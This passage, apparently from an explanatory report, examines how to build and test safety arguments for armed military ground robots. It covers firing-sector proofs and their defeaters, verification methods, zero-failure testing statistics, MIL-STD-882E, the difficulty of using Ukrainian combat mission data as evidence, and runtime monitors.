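| Firing circuit | No round leaves the barrel without the computer's permission | Circuit analysis; tests with deliberate faults | Nothing but the circuit can set off a round |

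Looking for defeaters means looking for ways each row could be wrong. An operator who swaps the edges, marking the bridge as the left and the church as the right, would assign the robot a 300° sector that leaves out the ground it should cover. Software that rejected any sector wider than 120° would catch this. If the heading sensor uses magnetic north and the map uses true north, their headings could differ by more than 10° in some places, well over the margin. A very hot machine gun can fire a round without anyone pulling the trigger, and no check in the firing circuit would prevent that.

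The broken drive at Lohatla suggests a defeater for the turret row. If the drive broke similarly on this robot, and the angle sensor were on the motor side of the break, the computer would keep receiving the old angle while the gun swung freely. Mechanical end-stops would help, but they limit only θ. The stops turn with the hull, so they protect a particular piece of ground only while the robot stays still.

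The assumption that the satellite signals are genuine is the easiest for an enemy to break. The signals are weak, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them, which is called spoofing. If spoofing moves the robot's estimated position 200 m sideways, the calculated bearing of a landmark 500 m away shifts by arctan(200/500), or about 22°. Even after the 6° margin, the gun could fire about 16° outside the true sector, or roughly 140 m to the side at that distance. This could happen with every sensor in the turret working properly and the software following its rule exactly.

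One remedy is for the operator to point the gun's camera at the church and the bridge and store the turret angle for each. The sector then no longer depends on satellite positioning, as long as the robot stays still. The operator has to repeat the procedure after each move, and smoke could hide the landmarks. The remedy therefore replaces one assumption with two others, but a crew can check both more easily.

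### What each method can establish

Model checking can establish that a design never breaks a rule. Engineers describe the software as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and a program called a model checker then goes through every state the model can reach. If a state breaks the rule, the model checker prints the steps that led there. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a design for a ground robot that patrols a nuclear store. A supervising program slows the robot when radiation is high and stops it when radiation is critical. The model of this supervising program had 209 states and 415 steps, and the check established that it could never get stuck.

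For the firing sector, model checking would be good at finding timing errors. Suppose the software checks the gun's bearing when the operator presses the trigger, but a slow radio link delays the command to fire by two seconds. The turret could turn 40° in that time. Testers might never produce this exact sequence, but a model checker would find it if the model included the delay.

Mathematical proof can also deal with quantities that vary continuously. For example, the argument that errors of no more than 6° keep every round in the sector is a very small proof that holds for every possible heading and turret angle. Engineers can also calculate probabilities from a model. Abeywickrama and colleagues did so for events such as the patrol robot entering a forbidden zone, but they had to supply the chance of entering one at each step, so the result can be no more accurate than that estimate.

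Simulation can cover thousands of cases, including ones too dangerous to try with real people, but it includes only the physics and unexpected events that someone has programmed into it. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic system for grasping space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it and ran tests both in simulation and on real equipment. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not fit the hardware's limitations. Similarly, a simulated turret might stop exactly on command, while a real one overshoots because of worn gears and recoil.

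Physical trials include the effects of worn gears even if nobody thought of them. But trials are slow and expensive, so they cover few cases, and detecting a rare failure may take far more hours of testing than an army can pay for. Trials also cover only the conditions on the day, so a turret that passes in dry June weather may behave differently with ice in the turret ring.

Learned components need different methods, because there are no written rules to check. A common approach is to take one image and prove that small changes cannot alter the network's answer. If x is the image and f(x) is the label that the network gives it, the engineers try to show that

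f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where x′ is the altered image and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel. A successful proof rules out errors from slight noise in that image, but not errors in a picture of the same soldier from another side. Engineers also have no formula for what a soldier looks like, so they cannot state the full requirement that they would like to prove. Farrell and colleagues report progress in analysing networks by themselves, but consider it an open problem to turn those results into guarantees about a whole system.

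They also point out that counting errors is not enough, because the consequences differ. An overall accuracy figure would count a car's mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign, which makes it stop unnecessarily, the same as mistaking it for a 30 mph sign, which could cause a crash. Similarly, an armed robot that mistakes a bush for a boulder takes a detour, but one that mistakes a wounded soldier for a bush may drive over him.

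The sector claim avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on recognising anything, so the camera software can't make it false by mistaking something for a target. This is a good reason to build the most important safety claims on parts that engineers can analyse fully. Farrell and colleagues suggest that limiting AI to parts that are not safety-critical may be a sensible boundary for now.

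Engineers usually combine these methods because each leaves gaps that another can partly fill. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which a robot handed table legs to a person. Its engineers used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and corrected the models in one method with results from the others. There is still no agreed way to combine such results into one level of confidence. Two methods may also appear to support the same claim when they have checked slightly different properties.

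### When a correct proof fails to protect

Spoofing makes the proof about the firing sector useless by breaking one of its assumptions. A proof can also fail because the model is wrong. The formula β = ψ + θ is correct only on level ground. If the robot stands across a side slope of angle φ, with its barrel parallel to the deck, the gun's bearing relative to the hull is not θ but

arctan(tan θ × cos φ)

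With the turret at 45° on a slope of 20°, this gives 43.2°, an error of 1.8° that the table of limits leaves out. The total error could then reach 7.8°, which is more than the margin. The mathematics of the original proof is correct, and the results of a test on a flat range would match it.

According to Leahy and colleagues, engineers often cannot verify a complex system itself, so they verify a model of it. They cannot model features of the surroundings that they don't know about, and the surroundings may change after they build the model. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) considers robots that make their own maps out of date by moving mapped objects, and proposes updating the map after each action. In war, other people change the surroundings too. If a shell demolishes a church used as a landmark, an operator checking the sector by camera may choose the wrong tower.

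Even with an accurate model, engineers may prove the wrong thing. The study of the nuclear patrol robot contains a small example. Abeywickrama and colleagues list a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers a slower "Caution" mode. They express it as

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

where rad = 1 stands for warning-level radiation and sw = 1 for Caution mode. The formula actually means that, with probability 1, the robot will at some point be in Caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that slowed down for the first warning and ignored the second would satisfy the formula but break the guarantee. The study also includes a separate check that each radiation reading leads to the right speed command, so the mismatch may be harmless there. But a team that relied on this formula alone would have a correct answer to the wrong question.

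The sector claim has a similar weakness. If friendly troops move into the sector, the robot can shoot them without breaking the rule, and only validation would reveal this.

### The CoHoMa challenge

Farrell and colleagues compare eleven autonomous systems and class only one, CoHoMa, as defence. CoHoMa is a French Army challenge about cooperation between people and robots. The Army's innovation unit, Battle-Lab Terre, organised the second edition in 2022. *Multi-Robot Task Planning to Secure Human Group Progress* (Godet, Lesire and Bit-Monnot, 2023) describes one team's entry. Four operators had to take an armoured vehicle across dangerous ground with the help of six ground robots and three drones. Red cubes a metre wide represented explosive traps, which the team had to find and then avoid or disable. Neither account describes an armed robot.

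The team's software proposed which robot should go where, and an operator could change each plan and had to approve it. The robots tended to report several false obstacles beside a real one, so they could not mark traps themselves. An operator had to confirm each obstacle before the software used it in a plan.

Godet and colleagues tested the planning software on an example with one drone, one ground robot and one group of people. At first the software took more than five minutes to produce each plan. After they simplified how it represented the task, it found the same plans in 9 to 14 seconds. This is good evidence that the software became fast enough to be useful, but little evidence that it is safe. The test also used far fewer robots than the team's real fleet of nine.

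Some of the assumptions behind the plans would matter a great deal in an assurance case. The software ignored communication problems and treated the batteries as unlimited. It allowed people to advance along a path once a drone and a ground robot had both explored it and no obstacle had been recorded. It treated anything unrecorded as absent, so if both robots missed a trap, its plan could be correct according to the model and still lead the vehicle onto the trap. Godet and colleagues do not report how often the robots missed traps.

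Farrell and colleagues describe the evidence from CoHoMa as preliminary and based on scenarios, drawn from physical experiments and simulation. The challenge did not specify which tasks the robots should do autonomously, and there were still no guarantees for three important behaviours:

- A robot that cannot find a way forward should stop and warn its operator.
- A robot that loses communication should go back the way it came.
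- A ground robot and a drone should be able to disable a trap together.

The planning software had ignored communication problems, so its results cannot be used as evidence for the second behaviour. These are basic abilities for an unarmed robot, and an armed one would need evidence for them as well as for its gun.

### Keeping the case valid after an update

An assurance case describes one version of a machine. Suppose a software update lets the turret in the worked example turn at 30° per second instead of 20°. The turret can then turn 3° between the check and the shot, which raises the total possible error from 6° to 7°. The update might help the gun follow a moving target, but the sector claim would be invalid until the engineers widened the margin or shortened the delay.

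Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a procedure for such changes, as part of what they call continuous assurance. It works roughly as follows:

1. While building the original case, engineers link each claim to the model and evidence behind it, and estimate how much work it would take to produce that evidence again.
2. After an update, they collect the changes to the model, along with any incident reports and records of broken assumptions.
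3. They classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.
4. They decide which of the invalid and uncertain claims to deal with first, according to their importance for safety and the cost of new evidence.
5. They produce the new evidence by proof, simulation or manual review, and record the new version of the claim.

The claim about turret control would be invalid for the faster turret. The claim about operator entry would still be valid if the update did not change the screens and menus. If the update also changed the program that smooths the heading readings, the claim about the heading sensor would be uncertain until someone repeated the comparison with surveyed bearings. Rechecking only the affected claims is much less work than rebuilding the whole case.

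Only part of the procedure exists so far. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a tool that reruns the probability calculations when an engineer saves a changed list of properties, and then redraws the matching part of the argument. Engineers still have to link the model-checking results by hand and add the labels that would support later updates. The team tried the tool on one illustrative scenario and left the stages after deployment for future work. The tool works from a model, so someone has to confirm separately that the new software on the robot matches that model.

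Information from robots in use can also show that a case is out of date. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) says that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, attaches performance indicators to parts of the argument. For the sector claim, a runtime monitor could count how often the heading sensor disagrees with the camera by more than 2°. If the number rose after an update, the engineers would have to recheck the claim, even if no shot had yet gone in the wrong direction.

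Safety cases are currently slow and expensive to maintain. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that engineers update them largely by hand, with frequent errors, and tend to overestimate what a change affects. Teams then repeat work unnecessarily. A unit whose robots get new software every few weeks could easily fall behind, and some robots might run a version that no current case covers. The unit would need at least a record of which version each robot has, and a rule for what a robot may do until its case is up to date. Such a rule might let the robot drive without ammunition.

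### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics argue that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. Confirmation bias affects most people, and a manufacturer with a delivery date also has a financial reason to favour evidence of safety.

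The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol plane. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who reviewed the accident for the government, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as a paper exercise.

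One response is an independent review of the case. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with regulations. It also reports that most existing standards contained little about autonomy or uncertainty, so reviewers may not have much to compare a robot with. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had supported the work without reading the reports. Independent review therefore helps little unless the reviewers have time to examine the evidence and are free to refuse approval.

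Another reply is to make counter-arguments, or defeaters, part of the case. Engineers would record every defeater they found, along with any evidence that answered it, and mark those still open. For the firing sector, the list would include swapped edges, magnetic north, a slipping drive, a hot barrel, side slopes and false satellite signals. If they had dealt with all but the last, the case should show a serious open problem, not a score of five out of six. This answers Leveson's objection fairly directly, because it requires people to look for ways the system could be unsafe. But a team could still fill the list with easy objections and leave out the difficult ones.

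Reviewers can also estimate how confident they are in each part. The sector claim depends on five smaller claims. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each and the doubts are independent, the confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be as high as 95% if the doubts overlap completely, and it cannot be lower than 75% however they are related. Confidence in a case can therefore be lower than confidence in any of its parts. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that the argument needs a sixth claim that is missing.

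More elaborate methods update such estimates as new evidence arrives. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed a range of these methods in 2017 and showed that the methods can produce implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before being used to decide whether to field a critical system. Until then, confidence figures are probably most useful for finding the weakest part of an argument.

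A practical test of an armed robot may reduce bias more than any calculation. An army could give a separate team a spoofing transmitter and a week on a closed range, with the gun unloaded, and ask the team to make the robot's computer permit firing outside the sector. The team would succeed only by disproving the claim that the computer prevents this, so it would have little reason to assume that the robot was safe.

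## How much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose that team makes 100 attempts during its week and never gets the computer to permit a shot outside the sector. That is encouraging, but a robot that fails in one attempt out of 100 on average would still pass all 100 about 37% of the time. A longer run without failures supports a stronger safety claim, and testers can calculate how many attempts a given claim needs.

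### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability that a robot fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p, testers need enough trials that a robot exactly at that limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

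Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p.

For p = 0.001, the exact number is 2,995 trials without a failure. For p = 0.0001, it is 29,956. At 20 trials a day, the first test would take 150 days and the second a little over four years.

The 95% figure means that a robot worse than the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Robots that meet the limit often fail too. One with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. At 0.0001 the chance is 74%, so a manufacturer needs a robot about ten times better than the claim to be fairly confident of passing.

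Testers can allow for bad luck by accepting one failure, but the test then needs about 4,700 trials for p = 0.001, or about 6,300 if they accept two. They have to decide in advance how many failures to accept, because otherwise they could keep extending the test until the robot passed.

For very rare failures, the rule requires an impossible number of trials. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) give the example of explosives in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon. Armed forces typically want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a million or one in ten million, and showing this by testing would take 3 million to 30 million trials. Engineers rely on analysis instead, and Sparrow and colleagues recommend an assurance case that combines this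 analysis with all the other evidence.

### Assumptions that rarely hold in war

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use and that the software stays the same.

Repeating one run on the same dry afternoon adds little evidence. If trials come in batches of ten that all succeed or fail together, 2,995 trials give about as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the upper limit they support on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Image recognition has a similar problem. Developers have few pictures of rare events, so they reuse them, and Sparrow and colleagues note that this makes all the test sets look alike. If 3,000 tests for recognising wounded soldiers used the same 50 photographs 60 times each, they would give about as much evidence as 50 tests, which would support a limit of about 6%.

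Conditions on the range may also differ from those in the field. Suppose a robot fails on 1 run in 10,000 over dry ground and 1 in 50 over wet ground. It will fail about once in 900 trials if 5% of them are on wet ground, but about once in 100 missions if half of those are. Ukrainian robots that do well on test ranges often face their hardest terrain for the first time in combat, according to War on the Rocks' *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. Sparrow and colleagues argue that random sampling can't solve this problem because nobody knows, even without an enemy, how often each combination of circumstances will occur.

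An enemy who learns what makes a robot fail can make its test results almost irrelevant. If a robot fails only in one situation, which comes up in 1 trial out of 1,000, its failure probability in the test is 0.001. Once the enemy learns to create that situation on one mission in ten, the probability rises to 0.1, although the robot has not changed. According to War on the Rocks, Russia has used new jammers since mid-2026 against the frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink terminals depend on, so a good record with that link in the spring is weak evidence of how well it will work in the autumn.

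Each software update resets the trial count to zero for every claim it might affect. With an update every two weeks and 20 trials a day, testers would complete 280 trials on each version, enough for a limit of about 1.1%. They can rerun old tests to look for new faults (regression testing). Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) point out in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that software that keeps learning after release is even harder to test, because testers would have to predict how it might behave later.

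Crews also modify their robots. A Ukrainian company commander told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that his unit writes its own software and needs about a week to adapt each new robot to the front. Another unit can convert an assault robot into a supply carrier in about two hours, according to the news outlet NV. A robot in use at the front may therefore differ considerably from the version that passed testing.

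### Harm per failure and the length of the test

Let H be the expected harm per mission that an army is willing to tolerate, and S the average harm per failure, which depends on speed, weapons and surroundings as well as mass. Expected harm is p × S, so the army needs

p ≤ H/S, and therefore n ≈ 3S/H

With H set at 0.001 people hurt per mission, the requirements are:

| People hurt per failure (S) | Highest acceptable failure probability | Trials without a failure |
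|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 299 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 29,956 |

A machine that does ten times as much harm per failure needs ten times as many failure-free trials. This is the best argument for demanding stronger evidence from larger machines, but it applies only to the extent that harm per failure rises with size.

A "failure" here means an event that could hurt someone. A robot that stops in the mud has failed its mission, but the stop does not count against a claim about unintended shots. Engineers may want separate claims for collisions and shots because their values of S are so different.

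If the army sets one limit for a whole fleet, the number of machines matters as well. Take the earlier example of two heavy vehicles that hurt ten people per failure and 100 small robots that hurt one, and allow each fleet 0.01 people hurt per mission. Each heavy vehicle then needs a failure probability of at most 0.0005, which takes about 6,000 trials to show. Each small robot has a stricter limit of 0.0001, which takes about 30,000. But identical machines can divide the trials among them, so each small robot would need only 300, against 3,000 for each heavy vehicle. An army could probably finish testing the small robots sooner, provided it tests them in different conditions.

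### Whether the tolerable harm should be fixed

A fixed H protects bystanders equally, whichever machine is near them. It is also hard to manipulate, because people who want to field a robot can't raise the limit by promising larger benefits.

A fixed limit does not account for what happens if the army does the job without the robot. CEPA describes how a drone hit an armoured vehicle sent to collect a wounded Ukrainian, killing the driver. Six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to rescue the wounded man. War on the Rocks reports another rescue in which six robots were lost before a seventh brought back a soldier who had spent 33 days near Russian positions.

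Suppose soldiers who carry supplies on foot suffer 0.02 casualties per trip, and a robot doing the same job would cause 0.005. The robot's rate is five times a limit of 0.001, but keeping it on the test range while soldiers make 1,000 trips would result in 15 more casualties than using it.

This reasoning works best for unarmed supply robots, because the soldiers who run the risk also get the benefit. An armed robot may move some of the danger from soldiers to civilians, who gain nothing and have no say in it. Estimates of the benefit can also be weaker than they sound. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites a Ukrainian General Staff statement that robots have cut casualties by up to 30%, but War on the Rocks describes the same percentage as a 2024 model's estimate of what systematic use could achieve.

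A sensible compromise would be to fix the limit on harm to civilians and let the limit for soldiers vary with the danger of doing the same task without the robot. This would not resolve the hardest case, where a robot protects an army's soldiers but endangers civilians on the same mission.

### The severity and probability matrix

The US armed forces do not set a single H. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, gives them a standard way to identify, classify and reduce hazards. It sorts each hazard by the severity of the worst credible result and by its probability, and reads the level of risk from a matrix. The probability ranges below are examples from an appendix and apply to the life of one item:

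| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

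A further level, "eliminated", covers hazards that engineers have removed. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it, so how much harm is tolerable depends partly on that official's judgement.

Both the matrix and the formula require lower probabilities for worse outcomes, but the matrix puts any fatal failure in the same "catastrophic" column, whether it kills one person or 20. Under the formula, a machine whose failure would kill 20 people needs 20 times as many trials as one whose failure would kill one. The matrix's probability rows are also broad. The "remote" row covers a thousandfold range, for which the zero-failure rule would require anywhere from about 3,000 to 3 million trials.

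Measuring probability over an item's life also makes short-lived robots look safer. With a failure probability of 0.001 per mission, a robot that survives four missions has a 0.4% chance of failing during its life, which is "occasional". One that survives 200 missions has an 18% chance, which is "frequent", even though it is no more dangerous on any given mission. The standard also describes each probability level for a whole fleet, which is a better measure when an army keeps replacing the robots it loses.

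For software, severity and probability are not enough to assess risk, since engineers can rarely estimate how often a software function will fail. The standard instead uses how much control the software has. Software with autonomous control over a potentially catastrophic hazard needs the most rigorous checks. Engineers must analyse its requirements, design and code, and test its safety thoroughly, whether it runs on a 66 kg robot or a ten-tonne vehicle. The standard does not specify a number of trials.

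MIL-STD-882E appears to be still in force. AcqNotes, a reference site on Pentagon purchasing, lists changes to it dated 27 September 2023. In 2024, NDIA, an American defence-industry association, published slides that mention 62 gaps a working group had found in the standard and a possible new edition, 882F. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a May 2026 safety instruction.

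### Getting more from fewer trials

Testers can often avoid thousands of ordinary runs by concentrating on the dangerous ones. Suppose engineers can show that a robot's turret control fails only on steep side slopes, and that 1% of missions cross one. The overall failure probability then stays below 0.001 if the robot fails on less than 10% of those crossings. Testers can show this with 29 failure-free trials on slopes instead of 2,995 ordinary runs. The saving depends on the 1% figure remaining accurate. An enemy could block the level road and force the robot over a steep slope on every mission, and the same trials would then show only that the overall failure probability is below 10%.

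Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to test whether the robot handles it safely. If a heading sensor fails on 1 mission in 1,000, testers would wait a long time to see the response. If they instead disconnect the sensor 299 times and the robot stops safely each time, they can show that it mishandles the fault at most 1% of the time. The chance of a mishandled sensor failure is then at most about 1 in 100,000 missions, a claim that would otherwise take 300,000 missions to test. The injected faults have to resemble real ones, because an unplugged cable is easier to detect than a sensor that drifts slowly.

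Simulation can supply far more runs than a range, but testers need to check it against field trials. The zero-failure rule also applies to this check. If 100 field runs all match the simulation, testers can be 95% confident only that the two disagree on no more than about 3% of runs. A million simulated successes would not remove that doubt, though many of the disagreements may be harmless. Simulation is probably more useful for finding failures than for counting successes. Sparrow and colleagues recommend using it to look for situations where a machine makes bad decisions, but a search that finds none does not give a failure probability.

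In sequential testing, testers check the result after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose they want to distinguish a good robot, with p = 0.0001, from a bad one, with p = 0.001, and accept a 5% chance of either mistake. Under the standard method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, they would accept a robot after about 3,270 trials without a failure. One failure would add about 2,560 trials, and a second failure within roughly the first 1,840 trials would mean rejection. This is no shorter than the fixed test for a good robot, but it saves trials on bad ones. A robot that fails once in 100 trials would usually be rejected within a few hundred.

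Staged release lets a robot start work sooner, in settings where S is small. With the same H of 0.001, a robot could begin after 299 trials if it worked without ammunition on a closed site, where a failure might hurt 0.1 people on average. Its work there would count towards the 2,995 trials it needs before working near soldiers with a loaded gun. But unloaded runs don't test recoil, heat or the firing circuit under real conditions, so they can't replace all the later trials. Haugh and colleagues also warn that autonomous weapons can be dangerous during testing itself, when the software is likely to contain major bugs and there is no operator to use common sense and prevent harm.

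### Judging the quality of decisions

All these methods count failures, but a robot can reach the right result for a bad reason. Suppose it drives past a wounded soldier in long grass. If it mistook him for a bush and missed him only because it was heading elsewhere, a pass-or-fail test records a success, even though the same mistake could cause it to run over a soldier in its path.

IDA's proposal was to look inside the machine. Sparrow and colleagues divide its decisions into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action, and want testers to measure each separately. For the robot in the grass, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

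1. Testers record the sensor data and the robot's world model, the internal database of what it takes to be around it.
2. They compare the world model with what was really there. If the soldier is missing or appears as a bush, perception has failed.
3. If he appears correctly, they check what the robot concluded. It may have predicted that he would move out of the way, which is a failure of reasoning.
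4. If the conclusion was also right, they check the action. A robot that knew he would stay there and drove on made a bad choice.
5. They trace the fault to its source, such as a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm, poor training data or a bad division of work between the robot and its operator.

A world model can be accurate but incomplete. A vehicle that brakes badly on ice may have correct information about its wheels and none about the temperature. Better code won't help then, so the vehicle needs another sensor. Other shortcomings are trade-offs. A radar that filters out weak signals raises fewer false alarms but misses more slow targets, so someone has to decide which mistake is worse.

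Sparrow and colleagues illustrated the need for such records with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. When they wrote, nobody outside the investigation could tell whether the car had misidentified her, predicted her path wrongly or left the braking to its human driver. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path. The car's recorded data made this diagnosis possible, and similar records from a test without a collision could have exposed the fault before the crash.

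This gives testers more information from each trial, but it does not replace the zero-failure rule, because a log shows what went wrong only in the situations that someone tried. Logs are also hard to read, because a robot's world model may look nothing like a person's, and engineers have to decide what a correct one would contain.

Progress since 2018 has been uneven. DARPA's programme on explainable AI, which was new when Haugh and colleagues described it, ended in 2021. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but in 2025 it cut the staff of the office that oversees such tests. Language models can now produce a plausible explanation for almost any action. Haugh and colleagues had already pointed out the difficulty that testers must check a machine's reported reasons against its internal states. Public accounts of armed ground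 robots, including those of the Fort Knox trial, still contain no separate results for perception, reasoning and selection.

### Combat missions in Ukraine as evidence

Ukraine's ground robots have completed more missions than any test programme could run. They completed 31,398 in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. If the October missions had been independent trials with no dangerous failures, they would support an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of a dangerous failure per mission.

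The army's count of successful missions does not show how often the robots fail, because units log only the successes. A total of 30,000 successes could come from 33,000 attempts or from 60,000. Units also earn points for each logged success, which they can exchange for equipment. This gives them a reason to report every success, but no comparable reason to report a robot that broke down or pointed its gun the wrong way.

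Even the totals are hard to reconcile. ArmyInform's *Machines Instead of People* (2026) gives an official count of over 66,000 missions since the start of the year, which NV dates to the end of July. War on the Rocks gives more than 100,000 by 20 August, and its rate of one every three and a half minutes implies that the count also began around January. The two sources probably count different things, since a single count would have had to rise by some 34,000 missions in 20 days, more than in all of October, the record month.

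Russian losses are no clearer. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the General Staff's own tally is 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026).

The most useful figures come from individual soldiers. A commander told NV that a robot lasts three or four missions near Kupiansk and around 15 to 20 in other areas. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, reports the same three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, and attributes the fall to drones and mines. Both accounts come from the Khartiia corps, so they may not be independent. An officer quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said robots fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions. The commander who spoke to CEPA had guided a robot carrying a casualty through 1.7 km of hostile ground while its connection kept dropping. He thought 95 of 100 such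 missions would fail.

| Account | Reported figure | Implied loss or failure per mission |
|---|---|---|
| NV and Mukhina, near Kupiansk | 3 to 4 missions per robot | 25 to 33% |
| Mukhina, earlier | 12 to 15 missions per robot | 7 to 8% |
| NV, other areas | 15 to 20 missions per robot | 5 to 7% |
| Lowy Institute, some conditions | 4 in 5 fail to arrive | 80% |
| CEPA, one kind of evacuation | 95 in 100 would fail | 95% |

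The first three rows assume that the average number of missions a robot lasts is one divided by its chance of being lost on each mission. All five rows are soldiers' estimates, and the last two concern unusually bad conditions. Good results can be just as unrepresentative. The Lowy Institute also mentions a single robot that made 18 trips in a month. Indyukhova (2026), in *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, describes a night when a drone set one supply robot's cargo on fire while the other deliveries got through. Her account is one of the better ones because she was there, but it covers only one night.

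Some units publish totals without the figures needed to calculate a rate. According to London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets*, the Artan special operations unit said its robots had travelled 4,258 km in the summer of 2026, rescued 45 soldiers and delivered more than 41 tonnes. The unit did not disclose how many robots it used or how many journeys they made.

Hostile fire makes robots look less reliable than they are, since a drone can destroy a machine that was working, but it also hides faults. A robot that stops because of a software error and then gets hit will probably count as a combat loss. And with a 30% chance of destruction on each mission, fewer than 1 robot in 1,000 would survive 20 missions, so a fault that takes 20 missions to develop would almost never appear.

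Crews vary in experience, just as conditions vary. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that many units receive robots with little idea of how to plan missions or choose between models. A failure rate that combined their results with those of experienced units would not accurately describe either group.

Most of this experience has little to do with weapons. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, combat accounts for 2% of ground-robot tasks, according to War on the Rocks, and a Ukrainian officer told Janes that ground robots carry out a very small portion of lethal attacks. If 2% held for the whole army, about 630 of October's missions involved combat. Even if none of those missions had an unintended engagement, that record would support only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 200 missions. It would also be evidence mostly about human operators,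 who control nearly all the guns.

Large attacks with armed robots have not supplied the missing safety evidence. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the assault. A robot that a drone destroys on the way has no chance to shoot the wrong person, so the absence of such errors does not show that it is safe.

An army could use such missions as evidence only if it recorded every attempt, including the software version, the conditions, the cause of each failure and every movement or shot that the operator did not intend. Ukraine could add most of this to Delta, the battlefield-management software in which it already tracks its missions. It would probably also have to award points for honest reports of failure.

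## Limits that act while the robot is operating

Testing cannot realistically find every fault in a robot, so engineers also add limits that reduce the harm when a fault appears in use. Some are software, such as a program that checks each command before the robot carries it out. Others are simple physical limits, such as a steel stop on a turret or a half-filled ammunition box.

### How a runtime monitor works

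A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks a machine's actions as it operates and can block or replace them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He fainted during a turn of nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, the monitor, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

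The same design can supervise software instead of a pilot. Engineers call one common version the Simplex architecture. On a driving robot it could work like this:

1. The main controller, which may be too complex for anyone to verify fully, proposes an action, such as driving on at 5.5 m/s.
2. The monitor predicts what would happen if the robot did this for one more control cycle, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then braked.
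3. If the robot would still stop short of every obstacle, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it would not, the monitor gives control to the fallback, a simple verified program that brakes.
5. The main controller gets control back once the danger has passed. In a stricter "latched" design, it has to wait for a further condition, such as an operator confirming that the way is clear.

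The monitor has to look ahead because a robot can be past saving before it has broken any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore lets the robot continue only while

D ≥ vτ + v²/(2μg)

where D is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, τ the time that the monitor and brakes take to respond, and v²/(2μg) the braking distance. At 5.5 m/s on firm ground (μ = 0.5), with a response time of 0.3 seconds, the robot must start to brake at least 4.7 m away.

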